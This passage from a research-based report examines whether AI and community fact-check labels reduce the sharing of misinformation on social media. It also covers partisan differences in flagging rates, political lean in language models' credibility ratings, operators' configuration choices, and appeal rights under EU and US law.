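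Sharing can also signal loyalty to a political side or a friend. In a study by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, participants were only slightly more likely to say they would share true headlines than false ones, but much more likely to say they would share headlines that favoured their own party. They would have considered sharing 37.4% of the false headlines that favoured their party, a substantially higher percentage than for true headlines that favoured the other party. A possible sign of personal loyalty comes from X, where Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that fact-checking notes shortened long chains of reposts more than the drop in total reposts would explain. They suggest that people feel more obliged to support someone they follow than a stranger whose post reaches them through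 several others. People who follow an author may also hold the same beliefs as the author.

Concern for reputation would produce the opposite gap, reducing sharing but not belief. Someone who still believes in hot lemon water may not want her friends to see her repost a claim marked "likely false". The evidence for this is thin. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts and likes much more than replies. They acknowledge that some people may have still agreed with the posts but become less willing to show it, but they couldn't test this because they didn't measure beliefs.

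Finally, most people share very little, which leaves few shares for a label to prevent. In Epstein and colleagues' simulated feed, participants shared about 4% of false news posts that showed no earlier shares. A label that stopped all of that sharing would lower the rate by only about 4 percentage points. Small changes are also hard to detect. A researcher needs just under 400 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, but about 6,700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%, which is also a cut of one-fifth. A small experiment may therefore find no effect on sharing even when the label has a useful effect.

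### Four sources of the same warning

*Effects of Credibility Indicators on Social Media News Sharing Intent*, by Yaqub and colleagues, is the usual source for the idea that readers pay less attention to a warning from AI than to one from people. More than 1,500 Americans took part. According to Bikoff (2020), the researchers used 72 headlines (24 true, 24 false and 24 satirical) and showed each person 12 of them in random order.

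A control group saw no warnings. The other participants saw a red line of text under every false or satirical headline, warning that its credibility was disputed by "multiple fact-checking journalists", "major news outlets", "a majority of Americans" or "computer algorithms using AI". For each headline, participants said whether they would share the article with friends on social media, and why. The table shows how much less or more untrue news people who saw warnings intended to share than the control group did.

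| Source of the warning | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −43% | −61% | −40% | −19% |
| News media | −25% | −36% | −29% | −4.5% |
| The public | −22% | −37% | −17% | −6.7% |
| AI | −22% | −40% | −16% | +8.1% |

Warnings from fact-checkers had the largest effect in every party. The AI warning came second among Democrats, so its poor overall result comes from the other two groups. It increased sharing only among Republicans, although Bikoff's article can give the impression that it did so in general.

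The 8.1% increase in Republicans' sharing of untrue headlines is weak evidence that AI warnings backfire. If the five groups were the same size, each had about 300 people, only some of them Republicans. The increase is also relative, so if Republicans in the control group would have shared 20 of every 100 untrue headlines, it would mean fewer than two more.

Men intended to share false headlines one and a half times as often as women. The difference was largest for warnings attributed to the news media and the public. NYU Tandon also reports that the warnings influenced men less.

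All these percentages are relative changes, and NYU Tandon doesn't give the underlying sharing rates needed to convert them into Cohen's d. Bikoff reports that warnings made people 2.5 times less likely to share untrue headlines. That would be a 60% cut, which is hard to reconcile with the overall results in the table.

Only false headlines carried warnings, so the experiment can't show how much a mistaken warning would reduce sharing of true news. It also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have had much experience of asking an AI whether something was true.

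### Whether AI is still the weakest source

Hegemann (2025) revisited the finding about Republicans in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* because AI had since become part of everyday life. She showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The posts had either no label or one from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

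In this study, the AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most and consistently did better than the fact-checkers' labels, which had no reliable effect. Taken together, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Engagement meant any reaction, comment or repost, so an angry comment counted as much as a repost. The analysis left out people who never engaged with anything, which partly explains the high starting rate.

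University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports a different political pattern. Its two experiments involved 370 social media users in the United States and Britain and used news from 2020 and 2022. AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the news source's reputation. These results concern belief, so they don't show whether AI or human checks do more to reduce sharing.

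In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts had a larger effect on willingness to share than labels from a news-rating service. The type of task may also matter. In a study of 291 Americans, Penn State researchers found that people tended to trust AI more for scanning many posts for warning signs, and humans more for checks that involve piecing evidence together.

AI is therefore no longer consistently the weakest source, but these studies used different people, labels and outcomes, so they don't establish a new ranking.

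### How small changes add up

A small drop in each reader's willingness to share can have a larger effect on how far a post travels. Suppose the lemon-water post passes along a single chain of readers, as in the simulation for the 2022 experiment, but with no limit on the chain's length and the same probability *p* that each reader shares it. The expected depth is then

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

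If *p* is 40%, the expected depth is 0.67. If a label lowers *p* to 36%, a cut of a tenth, the depth falls by about a sixth, to 0.56. The difference grows when people share more readily. Lowering *p* by a tenth from 80% to 72% reduces the depth from 4 to about 2.6, or by more than a third.

On a platform, each share reaches many people at once, so a post's spread depends on *R*, the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. If each share reaches 20 new people and 5% of them share the post, *R* is 1. If *R* is below 1, the post eventually stops spreading, and the expected number of sharers, including the original poster, is 1 / (1 − *R*). The table shows what happens when a label makes everyone one-tenth less likely to share.

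| *R* without the label | *R* with the label | Expected sharers without the label | Expected sharers with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | No fixed limit | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The same label barely affects the spread of the first post and nearly halves that of the second. The third post can keep growing without the label but dies out with it. On a real platform, growth stops when a post runs out of new readers. The fourth post keeps spreading with the label, but more slowly. In the tenth round of sharing, it gains on average about 20 new sharers instead of 58.

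Data from X suggest that most posts are far from these dramatic cases. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that misleading posts would have received an average of 2,234 reposts if no note had appeared. The largest group of reposts at the same number of steps from the original post would have averaged 1,571. This group is usually the direct reposts, so roughly 70% of reposts would have come directly from the original. That share is consistent with each repost leading to about 0.3 more. At that rate, a label that made everyone 10% less likely to share would reduce total reposts by about 14%.

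This estimate averages over posts that spread in very different ways, and an unusually contagious post could have a much higher *R*. X's recommendation system could also add to the effect if it shows posts with fewer likes and reposts to fewer people.

### From stated intentions to real sharing

Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, tested whether people's willingness to share news in surveys predicts sharing on Twitter. They took political headlines from two earlier surveys with 993 participants and counted how often Twitter users had shared each one. Headlines that more participants said they would consider sharing got more shares on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.47 (0.44 in the paper's abstract).

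A correlation of 0.47 means the survey answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in Twitter shares, measured on a logarithmic scale. Surveys can therefore give a rough idea of which headlines will spread. Mosleh and colleagues compared headlines, not individuals, so their result doesn't show whether a person who says she would share a headline actually does. They also warn that something that changes people's survey answers might not change their behaviour on Twitter.

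Sharing rates differ too. Participants in the survey by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues said they would consider sharing more than a third of the false headlines that suited their politics, while people in Epstein and colleagues' simulated feed shared about one false post in 25. The task probably explains much of the difference, because survey participants were asked to decide about every headline, whereas people browsing a feed can scroll past. The headlines and participants also differed between the two studies.

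Simulated feeds are closer to real life because researchers can record what people click. However, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), participants still know they are in an experiment, and the social setting is limited. A person who clicks "share" in a simulated feed doesn't risk annoying her friends or looking foolish to them.

### What notes did to sharing on X

The best evidence from a real platform comes from a randomized experiment on Community Notes, which Twitter ran when the system was called Birdwatch. Until recently, only people wrote these notes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that users who saw notes on posts as they browsed were 25–34% less likely to like or repost those posts than users who saw them without notes. Processing delays put some people in the wrong group, so the true effect was probably larger. The authors worked at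 Twitter, and the data aren't public.

They also ran a survey in which notes made Twitter users about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post. So a good note seems able to reduce belief and sharing by similar proportions, even though people also share posts for reasons other than believing them.

Three later studies used public data to estimate how notes affected the total number of reposts. The researchers could not randomly assign notes to posts, so they had to estimate how many reposts the noted posts would have received without a note.

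X displays a note on a post only if the note's helpfulness score is high enough. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 posts whose notes had just passed this threshold with 711 whose notes had just missed it. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) matched posts with similar authors and content, and compared how reposting changed when a note appeared on one of each pair. Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that got a note with a weighted average of other posts that had been spreading in the same way until the note appeared.

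| Study | Posts with notes in the analysis | Reposts after the note | Reposts overall | Median wait for a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 575 | −49% | −16% to −21% | 14.3 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | about 20,500 | −62% | −15% | 18.1 hours |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 6,757 | −46% | −12% | about 23 hours |

The first two studies share three authors, so they aren't fully independent. Slaughter's team is separate, and its different method makes the agreement more convincing.

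These reductions are larger than the 25–34% in Twitter's randomized test, which measured likes and reposts per view. In the data from Slaughter and colleagues, new reposts fell by 46.1% and new views by 13.5%, so reposts per view fell by about 38%, which is close to the test's result. According to Renault and colleagues, X did not make posts with notes less visible, so the drop came from how people responded.

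Not all studies find that notes reduce engagement. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one in which users gained followers and engagement after a note appeared on their post, and another in which notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Renault and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found no effect. It compared the final totals of posts with and without notes, instead of tracking each post before and after its note. Because posts that get notes tend to be more popular to begin with, this comparison can hide a real reduction.

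Notes also led people to delete their own posts. Renault and colleagues report that a displayed note made deletion 80% more likely, while Chuai and colleagues report that it raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%. These results are nearly the same when both are expressed as odds. In Renault and colleagues' data, people deleted 8.6% of posts just below the threshold and 15.8% of those just above it, a 99% increase in the odds. A deleted post can't spread any further, so notes may reduce the reach of misleading posts by more than the repost figures suggest.

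### Notes that arrive too late

Notes reduced overall reposts much less than later reposts because most sharing had already happened. The two effects are related as follows:

overall reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

In the results of both Chuai and colleagues and Slaughter and colleagues, about three-quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that posts reached half of their 36-hour total in about six hours, and only 13.5% of displayed notes had appeared by then. Even the 9.7-hour median wait for a note in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* is past this halfway point.

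Slaughter and colleagues divided posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared:

| Time from post to note | Reposts after the note | Reposts overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

The slowest notes may have drawn attention to old posts. New views rose by 13.6% and new replies by 27.0%, although likes and reposts fell.

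The strongest argument for automated labels is therefore their speed. Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% instead of 15.3%. An AI label could appear within seconds. If it had a quarter of a note's effect but appeared from the start, it would prevent about as many reposts as the notes did.

An AI label may not reduce sharing even as much as a community note does. A note explains what is wrong with a post, usually cites a source, and appears only after people who often disagree have found it helpful. Only about one in ten proposed notes is ever shown. A two-word AI label has none of these advantages. It would also have to work on claims that are only minutes old, when the evidence is often missing.

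Twitter's own warning labels made no overall difference to how people interacted with posts, according to a study by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman cited in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). However, labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction.

### No randomized test of automated labels

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether automated credibility labels reduce sharing on a real platform. Twitter's randomized test used notes written by people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) put 1,614 AI-written notes on X, but they measured how contributors rated the notes, not whether the notes reduced reposts.

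A test of whether labels reduce sharing on a platform would be difficult to design because users affect one another. If the platform showed labels to a random half of its users, the other half would also see fewer false posts, since some of their friends would have seen a label and decided not to share. Comparing the two halves would therefore underestimate the effect on total spread. The platform could instead label a random selection of the posts its AI flagged as false, and compare how widely users shared the labelled and unlabelled posts. But readers might take the absence of a label as a sign that a flagged post was true, which is known as an implied truth effect.

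## The risks of labelling political content by machine

Wrong labels on posts about immigration, crime or elections can help one political side, unlike a wrong label on the lemon-water post. Even correct labels can look partisan if most of them appear on one side's posts.

Arguments about bias often mix up three situations. The machine may make more mistakes about one side's posts. One side may post more falsehoods, so that a machine equally accurate for both sides flags it more often. Or one side may distrust whoever runs the machine, however accurate it is. Better training and evidence can reduce uneven mistakes, but they won't stop an accurate machine from flagging one side more often when that side posts more falsehoods, and they won't make people trust a machine if they distrust whoever runs it.

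### Equal error rates, unequal flags

Suppose each of two parties' supporters write 1,000 posts in total, and 10% of the posts from Party A's supporters and 5% of those from Party B's are false. A checker flags 90% of false posts and 10% of true ones, whichever party the writer supports.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 50 |
| False posts flagged | 90 | 45 |
| True posts flagged | 90 | 95 |
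| All flags | 180 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 68% |
| Share of unflagged posts that are false | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Both parties can complain about the checker. Party A gets more flags, even though the checker treats both parties' posts the same way, while about two in three of Party B's flags are wrong.

The difference comes from the share of each party's posts that are false. For both parties, a flag multiplies the odds that a post is false by 9 (0.9 / 0.1). The starting odds are 1 to 9 for Party A and 1 to 19 for Party B, so a flag is right 50% of the time for A and about 32% of the time for B.

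The platform could try to make Party B's flags as reliable as Party A's by cutting B's false flags from 95 to 45 while still catching 45 falsehoods. A true post from Party B would then have a 4.7% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% for one from Party A, and A's supporters would have a good case that the checker was biased. As long as the parties post falsehoods at different rates, a checker that sometimes flags true posts can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags, so the platform has to decide which of the two it is promising.

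Flag counts alone don't show whether a checker is biased either. Suppose that only 5% of each party's posts were false, and the checker wrongly flagged 14.2% of Party A's true posts and 10% of Party B's. It would again flag 180 of Party A's posts and 140 of Party B's, but the gap would now come from its own mistakes. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent measure of how many of each party's posts are false.

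### Evidence that one side posts more falsehoods

Several such measures in the United States agree in direction. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study in *Nature* by Mosleh, Yang and colleagues. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the #Trump2020 users and 4.5% of the #VoteBidenHarris2020 users.

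The researchers also counted how often each group had linked to untrustworthy news sites before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated 60 sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. More conservative people also tended to share lower-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

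In its commentary on the study, Reason questioned who decides what counts as "misinformation". If fact-checkers lean left, a left-leaning definition could produce the whole difference. The ratings from balanced groups are a reasonable answer to this objection, though ordinary people may also give sites low ratings simply because they have never heard of them.

Site ratings also can't show whether a particular claim is false, and most posts contain no link. The study doesn't show that Twitter's enforcement was fair. Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons besides misinformation, and Rand, one of the researchers, said that the users they studied did not represent Americans in general. The study argues more narrowly that unequal penalties are not evidence of either bias or fairness when two groups behave differently, and this argument holds up well.

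Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to avoid the problem of biased judges by using X's Community Notes, which appear only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

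| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Posts with a helpful note | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts with a helpful note, because contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on their posts and raters accepted those notes 1.5 times as often. The higher acceptance rate suggests that partisan contributors were not simply targeting Republicans, since one would expect the extra notes to be weaker and to fail more often with raters of mixed political views. The imbalance was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the noted posts, and smallest for the economy, where they wrote 64%.

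The exact ratio depends on how the researchers identify a poster's party. It falls to 1.7 when they use only one of their two methods based on social connections, and is 2.1 when they use only the other.

Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans post more on X. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats had written more than Republicans. But this check did not account for how many people saw each post. People can only write notes on posts they see, so if Republicans' posts reached larger audiences, they would attract more proposed notes even if they were false no more often than Democrats' posts. This could explain part of the difference in proposals. It is a weaker explanation for the difference in acceptance, because that difference remained after the researchers allowed for follower counts and topic.

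A subtler objection is that Community Notes detects only falsehoods that people on both sides will admit are false. If one side's supporters defend their own false claims more stubbornly, fewer notes on those claims will pass. The data can't show whether this happens, or which side's false claims would be undercounted.

Politicians show a similar difference. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9% of the links shared by Republican politicians in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022. For Democrats, the figure was below 1% in both periods. These percentages come from a second database of site ratings, which the researchers used to check their result from NewsGuard's ratings. One explanation they consider is that people like to share attacks on their opponents, and the harshest attacks on Democrats tend to appear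 in lower-quality outlets. If so, the difference depends on the media system of a particular place and time, and a platform shouldn't build it into a checker as a rule about conservatives.

*@Grok Is This True?* found that the chatbots on X, Grok and Perplexity, also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask for checks on Republicans' posts. The chatbots' ratings are consistent with the other evidence but can't confirm it, because a machine with a political lean would produce the same pattern.

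### Evidence that machines err more on one side

Researchers have found a political lean, mostly in how language models judge news outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 news sites' home pages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse with reliable sites, and two of them, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, called about a third of those unreliable.

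The researchers compared the models' mistakes on equal samples of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sites. All six models wrongly labelled reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than reliable sites in the other two groups. In the two-party example, this would be a higher rate of false flags for one party.

Loru and colleagues think a model may give a reliable conservative newspaper a low rating because it shares vocabulary with a conspiracy site, not because the model has political loyalties. Extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the text that models learn from. An outlet's reputation seems to affect the ratings too. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 when it was given only a site's web address, not far below the 0.86 it scored with the home page.

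Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from their web addresses alone. The models' ratings favoured liberal sources. They also agreed with one another (an average rank correlation of 0.79) much more than with human experts' ratings (0.50). A platform that switched from one company's model to another's would therefore have kept much of the liberal lean.

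A language model's political lean can be more complicated than a preference for the left. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested language models with questions that contained false claims. GPT rejected false claims about Germany's far-right AfD more firmly than those about other parties, even where its knowledge of the subject was weak. Where its knowledge was firm and correct, it rejected 57% of the false claims about the AfD and 52% of those about the left-wing Die Linke, the two highest rates. Parties at either extreme may therefore be better protected from false rumours than parties near the centre.

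The labels that models assign also depend on who is speaking. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used models to repeat an earlier experiment on human coders and found that party names changed whether a model labelled a political statement as positive, negative or neutral. The University of Zurich describes research by Germani and Spitale in which models judged the same text differently depending on the author's supposed nationality.

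These results justify suspicion of any untested checker, but they aren't error rates for checkers in use today. Most concern outlets or the tone of statements, not verdicts on individual posts, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. A checker with web search can also use evidence to correct a bad first guess, if its searches aren't biased.

### How training changes whom a model believes

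Training can also give a model a lean that no one intended. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant by post-training. Post-training usually starts with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and continues with comparisons of better and worse answers. In their October 2026 study, AlDahoul and Zaki compared models before and after post-training to see whether a poster's job affected a model's verdict on the same claim.

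Researchers attached invented profiles to claims that PolitiFact had already rated. In a post about slot machines, for example, they changed only the poster's job, which was line cook, warehouse lead, accountant or company vice-president. They measured how much more likely the model was to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job.

Training also changes how a model responds to irrelevant details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour. The researchers measured these changes and counted an effect of the poster's job only if it was clearly larger.

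Only models trained with Tülu-3, an openly published recipe, passed that test. Llama-3.1 70B showed the job effect after Tülu-3 post-training but not after Meta's own. The effect was under one percentage point, but it appeared again in OLMo-2 32B, a different base model trained with much of the same data.

To find out what had changed, the researchers examined OLMo-2's internal numbers. A simple classifier could read the poster's job from them almost perfectly both before and after post-training, so post-training had not introduced this information. The researchers then shifted the numbers in the direction that separates lower-status from higher-status posters. This moved the base model's answers towards "true", but after fine-tuning on example conversations, the same shift moved them towards "false". The researchers confirmed the reversal on 400 new claims, using predictions they had fixed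 beforehand.

The practical effect was tiny. At every stage, about 2% of paired verdicts differed with the poster's job. In the base model, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 points, but after training they roughly balanced out. None of the seven commercial models that AlDahoul and Zaki tested judged posts by lower-status people more harshly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them slightly more leniently.

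The results for party labels matter more here but are less settled. On 552 politically neutral claims, the researchers compared profiles reading "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican". Post-training lowered the credibility two models gave the Republican's post relative to the Democrat's, by roughly 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points for claims near the middle of the scale. It shifted OLMo-2 about 1 point in the other direction. The first two models share a base model, so the direction of the shift seems to come from the base model rather than the post-training recipe. This was a secondary analysis, and the researchers did not repeat it on the commercial models.

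A platform could try to avoid these effects by hiding the poster's profile from the checker. But this would also hide useful information, such as a record of earlier false posts, and the wording of a political claim often reveals the writer's side anyway.

### When readers distrust the labeller

Even a politically neutral fact checker fails if half the public ignores it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested how much a chatbot's politics affects its influence. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and drew on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other was instructed to reflect right-leaning principles and drew on right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

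The 705 participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one. The table shows the average change in trust. The figures in brackets are sizes of Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from after the chat is higher than one from before, minus the chance that it is lower.

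| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 (0.47) | +1.09 (0.54) |
| True | False | −0.96 (0.37) | −1.02 (0.42) |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 (0.37) | −0.85 (0.41) |
| False | True | +0.45 (0.19) | +0.27 (0.14) |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a true headline was wrongly labelled "false", trust in it fell by about as much as a correct label would have raised it. Wrongly labelling a false headline "true" raised trust by less, perhaps because people already doubted such headlines. The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, although it doesn't indicate whether a headline is true.

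Readers' politics made little difference. In the first study, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust more when the chatbot shared the reader's politics, but the effect was negligible (Cliff's delta of 0.11). For false headlines, the chatbot's politics had no detectable effect.

The exception was a true headline that favoured the reader's political opponents. The researchers estimated that when such a headline was four steps from the reader on a seven-point political scale, each additional step between the reader and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. A liberal chatbot can therefore still increase a conservative's trust in a true headline that favours Democrats, but by less than a chatbot closer to her own politics would.

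The design probably overstates the chatbots' influence, because everyone had to talk to one before rating a headline again, whereas someone who distrusts a label on a real feed can scroll past it. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from being asked again, though that can't explain why trust rose after "true" and fell after "false". When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Distrust may therefore have most of its effect earlier, when people decide which chatbot to ask.

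A familiar name on a fact-check can also divide readers by party. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate. When participants knew which chatbot had written the check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Hoq and colleagues similarly found that ChatGPT's influence varied less with readers' politics than the influence of an institution's labels did.

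Readers who resist a bare label may be more willing to accept an explanation. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared simple expert flags with notes that explain what is wrong with a post. When a note replaced the flag on a misleading post that suited their own side, Trump supporters rated the post 4.5 percentage points more misleading, and Biden supporters 2.4 points more. Notes made no clear difference for posts that suited the other side, which people were presumably ready to doubt already. In Hegemann's study for the LSE USAPP blog, AI labels were more effective among Republicans than fact-checkers' labels, so distrust of human fact-checkers doesn't necessarily extend to machines.

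### What an operator could do

If readers follow a chatbot opposed to their views even when it is wrong, whoever configures the checker has a lot of influence. An operator could bias the results without writing any false verdicts.

The choice of sources can bias a chatbot's labels. In a study by He and colleagues, two chatbots ran on the same model, but the one with left-leaning sources labelled true headlines correctly 88% to 91% of the time, and the one with right-leaning sources 80% to 86%. The difference might have been larger if the researchers hadn't required both to consult fact-checkers. Letting the model choose the sources can also introduce bias. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that three small commercial models tended to favour left-leaning sources when countering political misinformation, or to stray from the sources they had been given.

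Instructions are even easier to change. When Yang and Menczer added one line telling a model that it identified as a Democrat or a Republican, its ratings shifted strongly towards sources on that side. Without such a line, the models' ratings were closest to their "Independent" ratings, and next closest to their "Democrat" ones. The "Independent" ratings agreed with human experts slightly better than the default ones did, so an instruction can reduce a lean as well as create one. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) likewise found that assigning a persona to a model shifted its political positions consistently and predictably. Readers don't see these instructions unless the operator publishes them.

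The threshold at which a classifier flags a post is the least visible choice in machine labelling. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested a GPT-based classifier on claims that PolitiFact had rated. At one threshold, it caught 92.3% of false claims but also flagged 47.8% of true ones. At a slightly stricter threshold, it caught 90.8% of false claims and flagged 34.3% of true ones. If these rates held for a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, the stricter threshold would flag about 128 fewer true posts and miss, on average, less than one additional false post.

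An operator could use the loose threshold for vaccines and the strict one for immigration, or the reverse. Neither rule refers to a party, and the operator could defend either as a judgement about harm, but the choice would determine whose true posts get flagged.

Every checker needs sources, instructions and a threshold, so these choices needn't be made with bad intent. But only a few companies can build and run the largest models, and He and colleagues warn that this gives those companies the power to steer what the models present as true.

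### Censorship or information

People who defend labels as information point out that a labelled post stays up, its author can reply, and readers can ignore the label. On this view, a label is more speech, and stopping a platform from adding one would itself be censorship.

Critics answer that labels are meant to reduce a post's audience, and that a platform differs from an ordinary speaker because it shows the same verdict to every reader and may show flagged posts to fewer people. Labels can also lead authors to delete their own posts. On X, displaying a community note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. That is a benefit if the note is right, but a false flag with the same effect would silence someone who had told the truth.

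Both sides have a point, because "label" covers different things. A sourced note that leaves the post's reach alone and lets the author reply comes close to just giving readers information, while an unexplained "false" that also sends the post to the bottom of the feed works much more like a restriction. It also matters who set the standard, because a label that a government demanded raises worries that a company's own opinion doesn't.

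The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Labels are one way to do that, but the Act doesn't require them, and it doesn't ban false statements that are otherwise legal. If a platform removes or demotes a post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. Under Article 20 the author can appeal to the platform, which may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. Under Article 21 the author can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. These rights depend on a restriction such as removal or reduced visibility, so an author whose post is wrongly flagged but keeps its normal reach may have none of them.

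In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves private platforms largely free to label posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove, rank or add disclaimers to posts in its main feed as the platform's own expression. It said a state can't override those decisions to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. The Court left some questions open and sent the cases, which concerned Texas and Florida laws, back to lower courts. Officials also may not coerce platforms into suppressing speech, and an executive order of January 2025 told federal employees not to take part in unconstitutional censorship.

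US federal law has no general equivalent of the DSA's rights to an explanation and an appeal. An author might sue for defamation instead. Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what users post, but it is a weaker defence for words the platform wrote itself. A court could still treat a credibility verdict as protected opinion.

The two approaches are now a source of conflict between governments. *Trump, Europe and the Battle Over Who Controls Free Speech* (Heinze and Tuters, 2026) describes growing tension between the Trump administration and Europe over the DSA and online censorship. In November, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter from a group that works against disinformation, covered US attacks on such work, the DSA's election guidelines and a veto in Poland. Another edition that month reported that the European Commission's DSA enforcement was understaffed,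 so people may wait a long time to benefit from their rights under the law. EU DisinfoLab also covered "technical incidents" that had restricted political accounts in Brazil and the United States around elections. Whatever caused those incidents, a mistake in the last days of a campaign is hard to undo and can easily look deliberate.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a mistaken label, but usually too late to prevent the damage. Much of a post's sharing happens within hours, so if an author wins an appeal the next day, most of the post's readers may have already seen it with the label.

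The number of appeals is another difficulty. The checker in the two-party example flags 185 true posts out of 2,000. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 92,500 posts a day on a platform with a million daily political posts. If one in ten of their authors appealed, human reviewers would have more than 9,000 cases a day, in addition to appeals from people whose posts were false.

An author also needs to see the evidence behind a label to appeal against it. According to *Fact-check?*, only 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests in early 2026 named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. An author can show that a cited article is out of date or about something else, but has little to dispute if the answer only says "reports indicate".

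Removing a false flag leaves the post with no label, and readers who saw the flag may never learn that it was wrong. A visible correction would help more, but not every system can show one. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked Grok to check, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear under a post.

Platforms shouldn't treat appeals as a measure of bias. If one party's supporters are angrier about labels and appeal every flag, while the other's appeal only the most obvious mistakes, the share of appeals that succeed will differ between the parties even when the checker is equally accurate for both.

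### Publishing error rates by party

Regular audits would be a better measure. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, but not by political party.

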